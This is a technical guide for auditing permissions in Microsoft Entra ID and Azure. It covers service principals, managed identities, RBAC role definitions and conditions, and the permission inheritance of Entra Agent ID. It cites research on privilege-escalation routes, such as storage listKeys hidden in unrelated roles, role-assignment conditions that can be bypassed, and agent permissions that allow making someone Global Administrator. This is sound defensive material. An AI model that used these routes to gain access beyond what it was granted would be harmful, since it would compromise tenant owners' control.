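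Compass Security finds such applications in the vast majority of tenants it reviews. Most of the applications have no privileged directory role, but they often hold extensive application permissions. Midnight Blizzard used such an application to move from a test tenant into Microsoft's corporate tenant.

The customer has few ways to limit sign-ins by these applications. Conditional Access, the Entra feature that allows or blocks sign-ins according to conditions such as location, can cover an organisation's own single-tenant applications with an extra licence. It doesn't cover applications from other tenants, so a customer can't, for example, accept sign-ins only from the vendor's network addresses. The customer does control which permissions it grants, and Compass Security suggests asking the vendor of an indispensable application whether the application can work with less access.

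Microsoft's own services also have their registrations outside the customer's tenant. An auditor should separate them from the third-party applications early, or the list of foreign applications will be too long to read. The verifiedPublisher property helps identify the third-party applications, although verification is not evidence that a publisher protects its credentials well.

### Managed identities

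The admin centre shows a managed identity's Graph permissions only under "Enterprise applications", one identity at a time. The identity's page in the Azure portal lists its Azure roles but not its Graph permissions, so the team that runs a virtual machine may never see that the machine's identity can also read mail. The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros had only four managed identities in the tenant and could have checked them by hand without much trouble, but wrote a script because people put off boring checks.

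Azure Automation runs scheduled scripts, and all the scripts in one Automation account can share a managed identity. That identity tends to accumulate permissions, because each new script may need another one and the old ones remain when a script is retired. Some of these permissions are outside Graph. For example, a script that manages Exchange needs the Exchange permission Exchange.ManageAsApp, and its identity also needs an Exchange administrator role. A resource-side query that covers only Graph shows neither the permission nor the role.

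### When the list is too short

You can't tell from an inventory alone whether it is missing service principals. The simplest cause of gaps is a script that reads only the first page of results. At 100 results per page, it would miss 1,900 of the service principals in a tenant with 2,000.

A filter can also leave out service principals. One reader of Practical 365 got 99 results from its script in a tenant with more than 300 enterprise applications. The reply traced this to a filter that kept only service principals with the tag "WindowsAzureActiveDirectoryIntegratedApp", although 99 results might suggest a problem with 100-object pages. The script in michev.info's *Reporting on Entra ID integrated applications (service principals) and their permissions* uses the same filter by default and has a switch to include the built-in service principals. The filter is useful for a report to busy administrators,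 but not for an audit meant to cover every service principal.

Both mistakes are easy to catch by comparing the spreadsheet with the total from Graph's `GET /servicePrincipals/$count`, which returns the number of service principals without the objects themselves. If the total is 2,000 and the spreadsheet has 1,640 identities, 360 are missing. The comparison works only if the spreadsheet includes identities with no permissions.

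Graph's results can also lag behind recent changes. Microsoft warns of replication delays for recently granted or removed app role assignments but doesn't say how long they last. Delegated grants have the same problem, though filtering on one clientId reduces it. An auditor may still see a permission in the list immediately after removing it, and should check again later before deciding that the removal failed.

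### What four tools collect

Few auditors need to write all the code for this themselves. The admin centre is the obvious place to start, and three free tools collect records for the whole tenant. Microsoft's *Export-MsIdAppConsentGrantReport* is a PowerShell command that reports on consent grants. LeastPrivilegedMSGraph is a PowerShell module that analyses Graph permissions, and EntraFalcon is Compass Security's tool for reviewing Entra ID.

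| Tool | Application permissions | Delegated permissions | Directory roles | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra admin centre | One identity at a time | One identity at a time | Direct assignments, without those held through groups | Those on app registrations, but not secrets on service principals |
| Export-MsIdAppConsentGrantReport | Whole tenant | Whole tenant | No | No |
| LeastPrivilegedMSGraph (Get-AppRoleAssignment) | Microsoft Graph only | Microsoft Graph only | No | No |
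| EntraFalcon | Whole tenant | Whole tenant | Active and eligible | Including those on service principals |

Microsoft's command needs only Directory.Read.All and outputs its results as an Excel workbook or as PowerShell objects for further processing. It includes managed identities but has no option to show only those. It sorts permissions by how privileged they are, and an organisation can supply its own table of categories.

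The third tool, LeastPrivilegedMSGraph, collects its data with *Get-AppRoleAssignment*, which is fast because it makes only three paginated queries. According to its documentation, the command typically takes 30 to 120 seconds on a large tenant. It saves time partly by omitting data. It doesn't request createdDateTime, so its output doesn't show when permissions were granted. For delegated grants it also doesn't request principalId, so the auditor can see that a grant covers a single user but not which one. The command covers only Graph and relies on the beta version of the API. Its documentation also lists AppRoleAssignment.Read.All as a required permission, though Microsoft's pages for these calls don't list it.

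EntraFalcon collects the most data, covering users, groups, app registrations, enterprise applications, managed identities and Azure roles. For each foreign application, it shows the permissions, the creation date, the last sign-in and whether it has been active in the past 180 days. Compass Security's *From Enumeration to Findings* (2026) describes a newer report that turns these records into a list of findings, which auditors can mark as fixed, important or false positives and export as JSON, CSV or PDF.

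EntraFalcon's findings on API permissions depend on its own ratings, which cover about 80 permissions, while Graph alone has more than 1,100. The tool also lists unrated permissions, so an auditor should review its full table of applications as well as its findings. For a tenant with 2,000 service principals, a reasonable plan is to use EntraFalcon for the first review and a short script for the lasting inventory. The organisation can then add details to the inventory that no tool can collect, such as each application's purpose and the person responsible for it.

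## How do you find out what managed identities can do to Azure resources?

An inventory from Microsoft Graph shows a managed identity's app roles and directory roles, but not whether the identity can delete a virtual machine or read a storage account. Those permissions come from Azure role assignments, which Azure stores separately. An auditor can search them with Azure Resource Graph, a free query service, separate from Microsoft Graph, that can cover every subscription in a tenant at once.

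Suppose the mail counter now runs on a virtual machine with a managed identity. The auditor has to find out which other machines can use that identity and which Azure roles it has. The auditor also has to look up the operations each role allows, because little of this is clear from the role's name.

### The resources that can use an identity

A user-assigned identity is an Azure resource with its own entry in Resource Graph, while a system-assigned identity appears only in the `identity` property of the resource it belongs to. A community query, KQL Search's *Managed Identity Assignments To Resource*, lists both kinds of identity with the resources they are assigned to. Its ObjectId column holds each identity's object ID in Entra ID, so the auditor can match the results to the inventory from Microsoft Graph.

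For a single user-assigned identity, the command `az identity list-resources` gives the same information. The sample output in Microsoft's *View associated Azure resources for a user-assigned managed identity (Preview)* shows one identity assigned to five resources: a production virtual machine, three web apps and a scale set, which is a group of identical machines. Two of the web apps have names that suggest sales software, and the third is called prodStatusCheck-US. If the identity lets the sales software write to a customer database, the status check can write to it too. The scale set is named "vmsstest", so test machines may also have the same access.

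The command needs only read access to the identity, and it lists associated resources even when the auditor can't otherwise see them. It can therefore reveal machines that a Resource Graph query missed. But it may leave out resource types that are still in preview, and Microsoft lists machine learning services among the omissions, so an empty list doesn't prove that an identity is safe to delete.

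Sharing an identity is often deliberate. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* describes user-assigned identities as more efficient in a broader range of scenarios. In its example, four virtual machines need access to two storage accounts. This takes eight role assignments if each machine has a system-assigned identity, but only two if they share one user-assigned identity. Besides the pooled permissions, one drawback is that logs of a shared identity's actions don't show which machine took them.

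One machine can also have a system-assigned identity and several user-assigned ones. Code on the machine can use any of them, and so can anyone who can run code there. The auditor should therefore add up permissions for each machine as well as for each identity.

An administrator can limit which types of resources a user-assigned identity can be assigned to. EntraDiff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reproduces an article on this setting in *Assignment restriction for managed identities* (2026). An identity restricted to Microsoft.Web, the provider for web apps, can't be assigned to a virtual machine. The setting is blank by default. It doesn't limit what the identity can access, so a restricted identity could still be an Owner of the whole subscription. EntraDiff's *Configure Managed Identities Assignment Restriction* (2026) records a correction from September. The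 portal displays a restriction to a whole provider as `Microsoft.Storage/*`, but commands and templates must use `Microsoft.Storage`, so an auditor comparing the portal with a template should treat the two as equivalent.

### Role assignments in every subscription

Resource Graph keeps role assignments and role definitions in a table called authorizationresources. An assignment contains the role's ID but not its name, so the query has to join the two kinds of record. This one is adapted from queries in Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC limits*:

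```
authorizationresources
| where type =~ "microsoft.authorization/roleassignments"
| project principalId = tostring(properties.principalId),
          roleId = tolower(tostring(properties.roleDefinitionId)),
          principalType = tostring(properties.principalType),
          level = tostring(properties.scope),
          condition = tostring(properties.condition)
| join kind=leftouter (
    authorizationresources
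    | where type =~ "microsoft.authorization/roledefinitions"
    | project permissions = properties.permissions,
              roleName = tostring(properties.roleName),
              roleId = tolower(id)
  ) on roleId
| project-away roleId1
```

Each row shows who holds a role, what the role contains and where it applies. Managed identities have the principalType "ServicePrincipal", like any other application, so the auditor has to recognise them by their IDs.

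By default, Resource Graph returns role assignments at the level of the query and below. An auditor who queries one subscription won't see that an identity is a Contributor on the management group above it, although the identity can manage everything in the subscription. To include assignments from higher levels, the auditor can set the authorization scope to "At, above and below" in the portal, or set `authorizationScopeFilter` to `AtScopeAboveAndBelow` in API version 2021-06-01-preview or later.

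Microsoft's versions of the query also keep only records whose IDs begin with "/subscriptions", so they leave out management groups unless you change that line. The query above omits the line, so it covers both subscriptions and management groups. It also allows for assignments at the root, above all management groups, where Azure assigns the User Access Administrator role when a Global Administrator turns on the switch described earlier.

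Several examples in Microsoft's *Azure Resource Graph sample queries by table* end with `take 5`, so an auditor who copies them unchanged gets only five records from a tenant that may have thousands.

Resource Graph returns only what the person running the query can read. If that person has access to 30 of 40 subscriptions, the results cover only those 30, and Microsoft warns that nothing indicates they might be partial. The simplest approach is to give the auditor the Reader role on the top management group, and then compare the subscriptions in the results with a list from whoever pays the Azure bill.

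The command line is useful for checking one identity, but its options are easy to misread. Without options, `az role assignment list` shows only assignments made on the current subscription itself. The `--all` option adds the resource groups and resources inside that subscription. According to Microsoft's *az role assignment*, `--all` doesn't include other subscriptions, so the auditor has to repeat the command for each one. The `--include-inherited` option adds assignments from higher levels, and `--include-groups` adds those made to groups.

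Microsoft describes that last option only for groups that a user belongs to. The REST API's `assignedTo()` filter is the safer choice for a managed identity because it explicitly accepts a service principal's object ID and includes nested groups. Microsoft's *List Azure role assignments using the REST API* says that only versions from 2022-04-01 onwards return conditions, so a script that calls an older version will report a restricted assignment as unrestricted. The records also include the date of each assignment and its creator's ID.

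Neither the command nor the REST call shows the access that an outside service provider has through Azure Lighthouse, which lets providers manage customers' subscriptions from their own tenant. A company that outsources its Azure administration needs to list that access separately.

Some role assignments in the results may belong to deleted identities, because Azure leaves a managed identity's assignments in place when somebody deletes the identity. The portal shows these assignments as "Identity not found". Microsoft recommends removing them because they count towards the subscription's limit of 4,000 role assignments.

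### Identities that get roles through groups

If a group holds a role, Resource Graph returns only the group's ID, so the results don't show that a managed identity in the group has the role. Identities also get roles through nested groups. If group A is a member of group B, an identity in A gets B's roles.

As with directory roles, the auditor can read the members of each group, including nested groups. For a single identity, it's quicker to use the Graph call in Microsoft's *List servicePrincipal transitive memberOf*, which returns all the groups a service principal belongs to, directly or through other groups.

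Removing an identity from a group may not take effect for hours. The identity's token records its group memberships, and Azure caches managed identities' tokens for around 24 hours. Microsoft says there is no way to force an early refresh. Until the token is refreshed, the mail counter could still use a role that no longer appears in any list of its permissions. Microsoft recommends assigning roles directly to a user-assigned identity if changes have to take effect quickly.

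### From a role to a set of operations

A role is a list of operations. The name of an operation gives the provider, the type of resource and the action, as in `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/write`. Microsoft's *Understand Azure role definitions* explains the four lists that make up a role. Actions and NotActions cover the control plane, and DataActions and NotDataActions cover the data plane. Azure subtracts one list from the other on each plane:

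- control-plane operations = Actions − NotActions
- data-plane operations = DataActions − NotDataActions

An asterisk stands for any text. `*/read` means every read operation of every provider, and `Microsoft.Compute/*` means every operation on virtual machines and related resources. The Contributor role has a single entry under Actions, `*`, and eight entries under NotActions, which exclude operations such as assigning roles. The asterisk also covers operations that Azure adds later, so the mail counter's Contributor role gains permissions with every new Azure service, even if nobody edits the assignment.

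An identity with several roles can do everything that any of them allows. Azure does the subtraction separately for each role and then combines the results, so an exclusion in one role has no effect on another. Two custom roles for cost reports show the difference:

| Role | Actions | NotActions | What the role allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export editor | `Microsoft.CostManagement/exports/*` | `Microsoft.CostManagement/exports/delete` | Everything with exports except deleting them |
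| Export cleaner | `Microsoft.CostManagement/exports/delete` | None | Deleting exports |

An identity with only the first role can't delete an export, but an identity with both roles can. A script that merged all the Actions and then subtracted all the NotActions would wrongly report that an identity with both roles can't delete it.

Microsoft says that "NotActions is not a deny rule". It is a convenient way to write a long list of allowed operations. Journey Of The Geek's *Azure Authorization* tests this with a custom role that allows everything in Azure's log service except deleting a workspace. Azure refuses when a user with this role tries to delete one, and the author then adds a second role assignment to show that the exclusion does not prohibit deletion. Similarly, the Contributor role's exclusions stop an identity from assigning roles only if no other role lets it do so.

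### Overlapping levels

The roles to combine include those assigned at higher levels. Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* gives the example of a user who is a Contributor on a subscription and a Reader on one resource group inside it. The Reader role has no effect because the user inherits the Contributor role on that resource group. Someone probably assigned the Reader role to restrict the user's access, and an auditor who looked only at the resource group might believe it had worked.

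Two assignments of the same role at different levels are also worth checking. If the mail counter has the Virtual Machine Contributor role on both a subscription and one resource group in it, the narrower assignment may be all it needs. Removing the narrower one would shorten the list but wouldn't reduce access. Microsoft has a query for finding these pairs, and suggests removing the broader assignment if the narrower one is enough.

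The role assignments on management groups are a good place to start reading. Each one applies to every subscription underneath, and the lists are short because Azure allows at most 500 assignments on a management group, compared with 4,000 in a subscription.

### Conditions and deny assignments

A role assignment can have a condition that limits when it applies. Some built-in roles also have a condition inside the role definition, so an assignment with an empty condition may still be restricted. The query above returns the assignment's condition in its own column and the role definition's condition within `permissions`.

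Conditions are hard to read at first because they start with the case they don't restrict. *Modern Adventures in Azure Privilege Escalation*, published in September 2026 by the security-testing company NetSPI, explains the condition in the Key Vault Data Access Administrator role. In simplified form, it requires that either the operation is not the creation of a role assignment, or the role being assigned is on a list of Key Vault roles. In other words, if the holder assigns a role, it must be one on the list. A second clause does the same for deleting assignments. Someone who saw the permission to assign roles but not the condition might think the holder was effectively an Owner, when the holder can only grant access to key vaults.

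Other conditions restrict much less than they seem to. When an administrator makes somebody an Owner, the portal recommends a condition that lets the new Owner assign any role except Owner, User Access Administrator and Role Based Access Control Administrator. NetSPI points out that the condition blocks only those three role IDs, so the new Owner can still assign any other role that can itself assign roles. The condition also doesn't stop an Owner from creating a custom role equivalent to a blocked one and assigning that. Microsoft closed NetSPI's report as "by design". An auditor should count an Owner with this condition as a full Owner.

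A condition can also fail because it doesn't cover every way to get the same result. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure role assignment conditions* gives the example of creating a file in blob storage, which software can do with either of two data operations. If a role includes both and the condition covers only one, the other remains unrestricted. A second role assignment without the condition also lets the identity bypass it.

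Azure prohibits operations through deny assignments, which block an operation even if an identity's roles allow it. Azure checks deny assignments first, then looks for a role that allows the operation, and finally evaluates any conditions. Deny assignments are stored separately from role assignments, so a list of role assignments doesn't include them. Leaving them out overstates what an identity can do, which is less dangerous than understating it.

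### What the role names conceal

NetSPI counted 897 built-in roles and 22,018 permissions in Azure in June 2026. No auditor can remember which permissions every role contains, and the role names don't reliably indicate them.

NetSPI looked for roles that contain `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/listKeys/action`. This operation returns a storage account's access keys, and anyone with a key can read and change all the data in the account's blob storage and file shares. Azure classes it as a control-plane operation, which is the category for managing resources, even though the keys give access to the data inside. The Owner role has no DataActions, so an Owner can't read files directly, but can fetch the keys and use them to read the files. An auditor who checks only DataActions will miss this access.

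NetSPI found the listKeys operation in 22 built-in roles, only three of which have "Storage" in their names. The others include Log Analytics Contributor, Azure AI Administrator, Virtual Machine Contributor and DevTest Labs User. Despite its name, the Reader and Data Access role lets its holder get a key that also permits writing. App Compliance Automation Administrator also includes the operation. Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Security* says this role is for working with reports and "related other resource objects", but lists listKeys among its operations.

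A role gives more access when it is assigned at a higher level. If an administrator made the mail counter a Log Analytics Contributor on the whole subscription, perhaps so that it could manage its own logs, the counter could fetch the keys of every storage account in the subscription. It could then access all the data those keys open, although it only needs to save one number in one account.

NetSPI also searched for `Microsoft.Authorization/roleAssignments/write`, which lets its holder give roles to others or to itself. It found the operation in 28 built-in roles. In 24 of them, a condition limits which roles the holder can assign. The four without a condition were Owner, User Access Administrator, Role Based Access Control Administrator and the Anyscale Platform Administrator Role.

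The first three exist partly or wholly to manage access. The fourth is for Anyscale, a platform for running AI workloads. Its description listed full access to Anyscale's resources and some administrative features but didn't mention role assignments. Anyone who held the role could become an Owner at the same level. The portal's recommended condition blocks three roles, and this wasn't one of them, so an Owner restricted by that condition could have assigned it.

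Azure's record dates the role to 4 May 2026. NetSPI reported the problem on 8 June. On 17 June, according to the timestamp in the new definition, Microsoft removed the role's operations for creating and deleting role assignments. Five days later, Microsoft closed NetSPI's case as a duplicate, so someone else had evidently reported the same problem.

Microsoft maintains the built-in roles, so the correction applied automatically for every customer who had assigned this one. But it wouldn't have removed any other roles that a holder had already assigned. Microsoft can also change what a role allows without changing the customer's list of assignments, so auditors should save the role definitions they relied on, with their `updatedOn` dates, and compare them with the current ones at the next audit.

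Before the Anyscale role, Token Security's *Azure's Role Roulette* (2025) had reported several other built-in roles that granted more permissions than Azure intended.

### Searching by operation

An auditor who reviews only the holders of Owner, Contributor and User Access Administrator would have missed the Anyscale role and most of the 22 roles with listKeys. It's more reliable to choose an operation first and find every role that contains it. NetSPI uses a filter in an undocumented version of Azure's API for role definitions:

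```
GET https://management.azure.com/subscriptions/{subscriptionId}/providers/Microsoft.Authorization/roleDefinitions?$filter=hasAllPermissions('Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/listKeys/action')&api-version=2023-07-01-preview
```

The request is read-only and returns the built-in and custom roles that contain the operation, accounting for wildcards and NotActions. The script must do some extra processing for data-plane operations. Microsoft hasn't documented the filter, so it could change or disappear without notice.

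The alternative is to download the role definitions and match operations against them in a script. A plain text search for "listKeys" isn't enough, because it would miss Owner and Contributor, whose only entry under Actions is an asterisk. The search should also ignore case, because some sources write the operation as "listKeys" and others as "listkeys".

Microsoft's list of nine operations that make a role "privileged" is a reasonable place to start the search. It includes creating role assignments and role definitions, and the wildcards for writing or deleting everything. It doesn't include listKeys, so you could overlook a role like Log Analytics Contributor if you relied only on Microsoft's label.

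The auditor can then filter the table of assignments by the IDs of these roles. For listKeys, the remaining rows show which identities and groups can fetch storage keys, and at what level. After replacing each group with its members and adding the resources each managed identity is attached to, the auditor can identify the machines whose code can open a given storage account.

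## Where are the permissions of AI agents recorded, and which are hard to see?

An ordinary program such as the mail counter has one service principal, so an auditor can find most of its permissions by listing that identity's grants in Microsoft Graph and its roles in Azure. But an AI agent can get permissions through several objects, and some agents have no identity of their own.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system of identities for AI agents, became generally available on 1 May 2026. Suppose the company replaces its mail counter with an agent that reads incoming invoices and answers suppliers' questions, and each of the company's 12 subsidiaries runs a copy. The company can create 12 agent identities from one blueprint in Agent ID, so each copy can have its own permissions.

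### The four objects

Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) describes four kinds of object. Each is a variant of something Entra ID already had.

| Object | Variant of | What it holds | How a script can recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | App registration | Credentials, requested permissions and inheritance settings | Object type agentIdentityBlueprint |
| Blueprint principal | Service principal | Permissions that agents can inherit | Object type agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal |
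| Agent identity | Service principal | One agent's own permissions and roles | servicePrincipalType is "ServiceIdentity" |
| Agent user | User account | Group memberships, roles and sometimes a mailbox | identityParentId has a value |

The blueprint principal represents the blueprint inside one tenant, and it creates the agent identities there. Its servicePrincipalType is "Application", so a script that checks only that field will misclassify it as an ordinary application.

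An agent user is an optional account for work that a service principal can't do, such as receiving mail in its own mailbox or joining a Teams channel. Each agent identity can have at most one. A list of service principals doesn't include these accounts, so the auditor also has to search the users. An agent user's identityParentId property contains the object ID of its agent identity, while the property is empty for people.

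Microsoft says agent users can't have privileged administrator roles, but Semperis, an identity security company, was able to assign them three of the 32 roles that Microsoft labels privileged: Global Reader, Security Reader and AI Administrator. It could also assign Exchange Administrator, which doesn't have the label. If somebody deletes an agent identity, its user account stays in the tenant. According to Microsoft, the account can no longer sign in, but Entra ID doesn't show it as disabled or deleted.

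### One credential for every agent

Entra ID rejects attempts to add a secret or certificate to an agent identity, which at least spares the auditor a search for hidden ones. The service that runs an agent uses the blueprint's credential instead, and gets a token in two exchanges:

1. It sends Entra ID the blueprint's credential and the ID of the agent identity it wants to use. Entra ID returns a token that is good only for the next exchange.
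2. It presents that token and asks for access to a service such as Microsoft Graph. Entra ID returns an access token with the agent identity's permissions.

Anyone who has the blueprint's credential can do this for all 12 invoice agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports that one blueprint can cover up to 250 agent identities per tenant, whereas an ordinary app registration has one service principal per tenant. The number can be higher because Microsoft applies the limit to other companies' management platforms that use application permissions, but exempts its own platforms (Copilot Studio and Foundry) and calls made for a signed-in user. Counting the agent identities whose agentIdentityBlueprintId matches the blueprint is better than relying on the limit.

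Even an exact count of a blueprint's agents can understate what its credential gives access to. Compass Security found the permission AgentIdentity.CreateAsManager in every token that a blueprint principal received, even when neither the portal nor Graph listed it. Someone with the invoice blueprint's credential could therefore create a thirteenth agent that inherits the same permissions as the other 12.

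A vendor can also publish a blueprint for customers to add to their tenants. The blueprint's credential stays in the vendor's tenant but works in every customer's tenant, as with the application that Midnight Blizzard took over. Each customer has its own blueprint principal and agent identities but can't see who holds the credential.

For blueprints in the company's own tenant, the auditor can check who can add a credential. Compass Security ran about 460 tests of what different roles, owners and Graph permissions could change, and 60 succeeded. Three groups could make every tested change to a blueprint: its owners, holders of the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role, and software with the AgentIdentityBlueprint.ReadWrite.All permission. Software with the narrower AgentIdentityBlueprint.AddRemoveCreds.All permission could add a secret.

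In these tests, the Application Administrator and Cloud Application Administrator roles, which can take over ordinary applications, had no control over agent objects. Microsoft's guide for administrators still names Cloud Application Administrator as a role for managing agent identities, so the test should be repeated before anyone relies on that result. Each agent also has a sponsor, a person who is accountable for its purpose. Sponsors could add other sponsors but couldn't change credentials. An agent's row in the inventory should therefore list its owners, its sponsor and the owners of its blueprint.

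### How an agent inherits a permission

An administrator can grant a permission directly to an agent identity, as with any other service principal. For the invoice agents, that would take 12 grants of the same permission. The administrator can instead grant it once to the blueprint principal and let the agents inherit it.

In Microsoft's system, an agent inherits a permission from its blueprint only if two conditions are met. The blueprint's inheritablePermissions setting, which the agent's developer controls, must cover the service that the permission belongs to. One of the tenant's administrators must also have granted the permission to the blueprint principal.

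Suppose the invoice blueprint makes all application permissions on Graph inheritable, but none on the company's own invoice archive. One subsidiary's agent might then have these permissions:

| Permission | Inheritable? | Granted to the blueprint principal? | Granted to the agent identity? | In the agent's token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User.Read.All on Graph | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group.Read.All on Graph | Yes | No | No | No |
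| Read invoices in the archive | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mark invoices as paid in the archive | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent can read every user's profile and mark invoices as paid. An auditor who lists the agent's appRoleAssignments sees only the permission to mark invoices. The permission to read profiles is in the blueprint principal's list, along with another permission that the agent can't use.

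A query on Graph's service principal returns the grant of User.Read.All but lists the blueprint principal as its holder, so somebody who looks up the agent by name will miss it. Yet the blueprint principal can't use the permission itself. When Compass Security examined the tokens of blueprint principals, it found only permissions for creating agent identities and managing agent users, whatever else an administrator had granted.

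The allAllowed setting makes every permission on a service inheritable. As Semperis points out, agents still inherit only the permissions that an administrator has granted to the blueprint principal, not every permission that Graph offers. But if an administrator grants Group.Read.All to the blueprint principal next month, all 12 agents get it, and so does every agent created later, with no change to the agent identities' own records.

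Microsoft encourages developers to make services inheritable in advance if future features might need them. This saves administrators from approving the same permission many times, but a single approval can then apply to every agent. In Microsoft's example of an agent for privileged operations, the developer deliberately leaves the service off the inheritable list, so each installation needs its own decision.

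Like an ordinary app registration, the blueprint has a list of requested permissions, and this list is no more reliable than an app registration's. An agent can request another permission later. If an administrator consents and the service's permissions are inheritable, all the blueprint's agents receive that permission, even though it was never on the list.

### Finding what an agent inherits

Published descriptions differ on which permissions agents can inherit. Datadog Security Labs and Microsoft's guide for administrators mention only delegated permissions, but Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* also includes application permissions. The narrower descriptions are probably out of date, since Semperis says the feature originally applied mainly to delegated permissions. Compass Security confirmed that agents can inherit application permissions.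 It granted Application.ReadUpdate.All to a blueprint principal and then found it, as an application permission, in the token of an agent identity under that blueprint.

Microsoft documents two settings for inheriting application permissions on a service, all or none, but Semperis found that Entra ID also accepts a list of individual app roles. A script has to handle that case as well.

The beta version of Microsoft Graph lists an agent identity's inherited permissions in two properties, inheritedAppRoleAssignments and inheritedOauth2PermissionGrants. Semperis queried the same agent through beta and through v1.0, the production version, and found the inherited grants only in beta. Microsoft's statement that inherited permissions are visible only in tokens, and don't appear on the agent identity in the admin centre or in Graph, is therefore no longer quite right.

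The properties are recent. Microsoft's beta reference didn't include them in February 2026, and its lists of Graph changes for May and June don't mention them. Many audit tools probably don't read them yet. For now, an auditor can work out an agent's permissions from the older records and use the beta properties as a check:

1. Read the agentIdentityBlueprintId of the agent identity, and find the blueprint principal with that appId.
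2. List the blueprint principal's app role assignments and delegated grants.
3. Read the blueprint's inheritablePermissions, and discard the grants that it doesn't cover.
4. Add the permissions granted directly to the agent identity.

The third step may be impossible for a vendor's blueprint, because the blueprint is in the vendor's tenant. In that case, it's safest to assume the agents inherit everything granted to the blueprint principal. Compass Security's EntraFalcon now also covers agents, and its reports include inherited permissions.

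For an important agent, it is worth asking the developer to decode a token from a test run. Application permissions are in the `roles` field and delegated permissions are in `scp`. Each token covers only one service, so an agent that uses both Graph and the invoice archive needs two checks.

### What Microsoft blocks, and what it lets through

Microsoft prevents agents from holding some of the most powerful roles and permissions. Agent identities can't be Global Administrators, Privileged Role Administrators or User Administrators. Microsoft's list of the roles they can hold includes Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Directory Synchronization Accounts, although the same page says "only lower privileged roles (such as a reader role)" are open to them. The list also includes Windows 365 Administrator, which, according to Compass Security, can manage security groups.

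Microsoft publishes a list of 59 blocked Graph permissions. Some of them, such as Application.ReadWrite.All and RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory, would let an agent take control of other identities. Others, such as Chat.Read.All and Files.Read.All, would give it access to a lot of private data.

Compass Security tested the blocks in 2026 by trying to assign 1,041 permissions on 79 services to an agent identity. Entra ID refused 97 and allowed 944. Most of the 944 are presumably harmless, but the researchers rated six of them as dangerous or relevant to Tier 0, the class of permissions from which someone can reach control of the whole tenant:

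| What the permission concerns | Name |
|---|---|
| Directory roles that are active | RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory |
| Directory roles that people can activate | RoleEligibilitySchedule.ReadWrite.Directory |
| Active access to groups | PrivilegedAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup |
| Eligibility for access to groups | PrivilegedEligibilitySchedule.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup |
| Privileged access to groups in general | PrivilegedAccess.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup |
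| Existing applications | Application.ReadUpdate.All |

Some permissions that agents can hold have much the same effect as a permission that Microsoft blocks. Application.ReadUpdate.All lets software add credentials to existing applications, which is one of the main reasons to block Application.ReadWrite.All. In a demonstration, researchers used an agent with RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory to make the owner of the agent's blueprint a Global Administrator, a role the agent itself could never have held.

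Microsoft does not appear to have closed these gaps. None of the six permissions is on its published list of blocked permissions, and EntraDiff's page *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to the documentation, showed no change to the blocked permissions as of November 2026. The page did show that Microsoft had relaxed another limit. The documentation used to say that agents couldn't have custom directory roles, and now says they can.

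Microsoft's documentation may not match what Entra ID enforces. Compass Security was able to assign the Security Reader role to agents before Microsoft's list of allowed roles included it, and Microsoft could also have blocked a permission without documenting the change. Whatever Entra ID blocks, an auditor can protect a tenant by searching the inventory for any agent identity or blueprint principal that holds one of the six permissions.

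Azure roles are a bigger gap. Compass Security saw no restrictions on them and could make an agent identity an Owner. This is consistent with Microsoft's documentation, which lets agent identities have Azure roles in the same way as other service principals. Blueprints can't have Azure roles, so agent identities can't inherit any from them. An agent can be an Owner of every subscription in the company even if it can't become a Global Administrator. The auditor can find such assignments with Azure Resource Graph by matching the holders' IDs to the list of agent identities.

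Group memberships need checking too. Semperis writes that only agent users can be members, but Compass Security lists group membership among the ways to authorise an agent identity. Microsoft also describes access packages, which are bundles of access that an agent or its sponsor can request and can include security group membership.

### Agents on ordinary service principals

Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry gave their agents ordinary service principals. The permissions of these agents are in the usual records, so the only difficulty is recognising the agents. The admin centre lists them alongside the newer agents, but they have no blueprint ID. Topedia's *Get insights into Microsoft Entra Agent ID apps with Microsoft Graph* found that the admin centre selects agents by their tags. A script can search for the same tags, which are AgenticInstance, AgenticApp, or anything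 that starts with "power-virtual-agents-".

Microsoft began moving Copilot Studio agents to Agent ID automatically in September 2026, according to EntraDiff's page on Agent ID. An auditor should check whether a migrated agent's old service principal is still in the tenant and still has its permissions.

Developers can also register agents they build as ordinary applications, and the directory then lists them like any other application. An auditor can see all of such an agent's permissions, but won't know that a language model decides how to use them unless a developer says so or someone has written it in the notes field.

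In Foundry, Microsoft's current platform for building agents, all the unpublished agents in a project share one agent identity, according to Microsoft. An agent gets its own identity only when somebody publishes it. Its Azure roles don't carry over to the new identity, so an administrator has to assign them again. The roles on the shared identity are easy to forget at that point, and every agent still in development can keep using them.

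### What an agent registry adds

A registry can help to find agents that the directory doesn't identify as agents. Microsoft retired its registry in the Entra admin centre on 1 May 2026. It now keeps the inventory in Agent 365, its product for managing agents, with a view in the Microsoft 365 admin centre. Custom agents that registered themselves through the old interface have to register again. Topedia's *Retirement of the agentRegistry API and new licensing requirements* reports that the new interface requires an Agent 365 licence.

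The agent counts in the API and the admin page don't always match. In michev.info's *First iteration of Agent 365 APIs now available on the Graph*, the API returned 165 agents, while the admin page showed 163 and one blocked. The difference is small, but it's a reason to compare the two lists instead of trusting either. A registry also omits any agent that nobody registered.

### Agents that act as a user

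Many agents work with the permissions of the person using them. If Ana in accounts asks an assistant to find an invoice, the assistant exchanges her token for one that lets it search her mail on her behalf. The inventory shows the delegated permission that allows this, either on an ordinary service principal or on an agent identity, which may have inherited it. Because the permission is delegated, what the agent can access depends on what the user can access, so the auditor should check whether any of the agent's users are administrators.

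Conditional Access policies that target agent identities don't cover requests an agent makes on a user's behalf, because Entra ID treats the user as the subject of the token, according to the documentation changes on EntraDiff's Agent ID page. A company that uses such a policy to block unapproved agents would need a separate policy for users to cover these requests.

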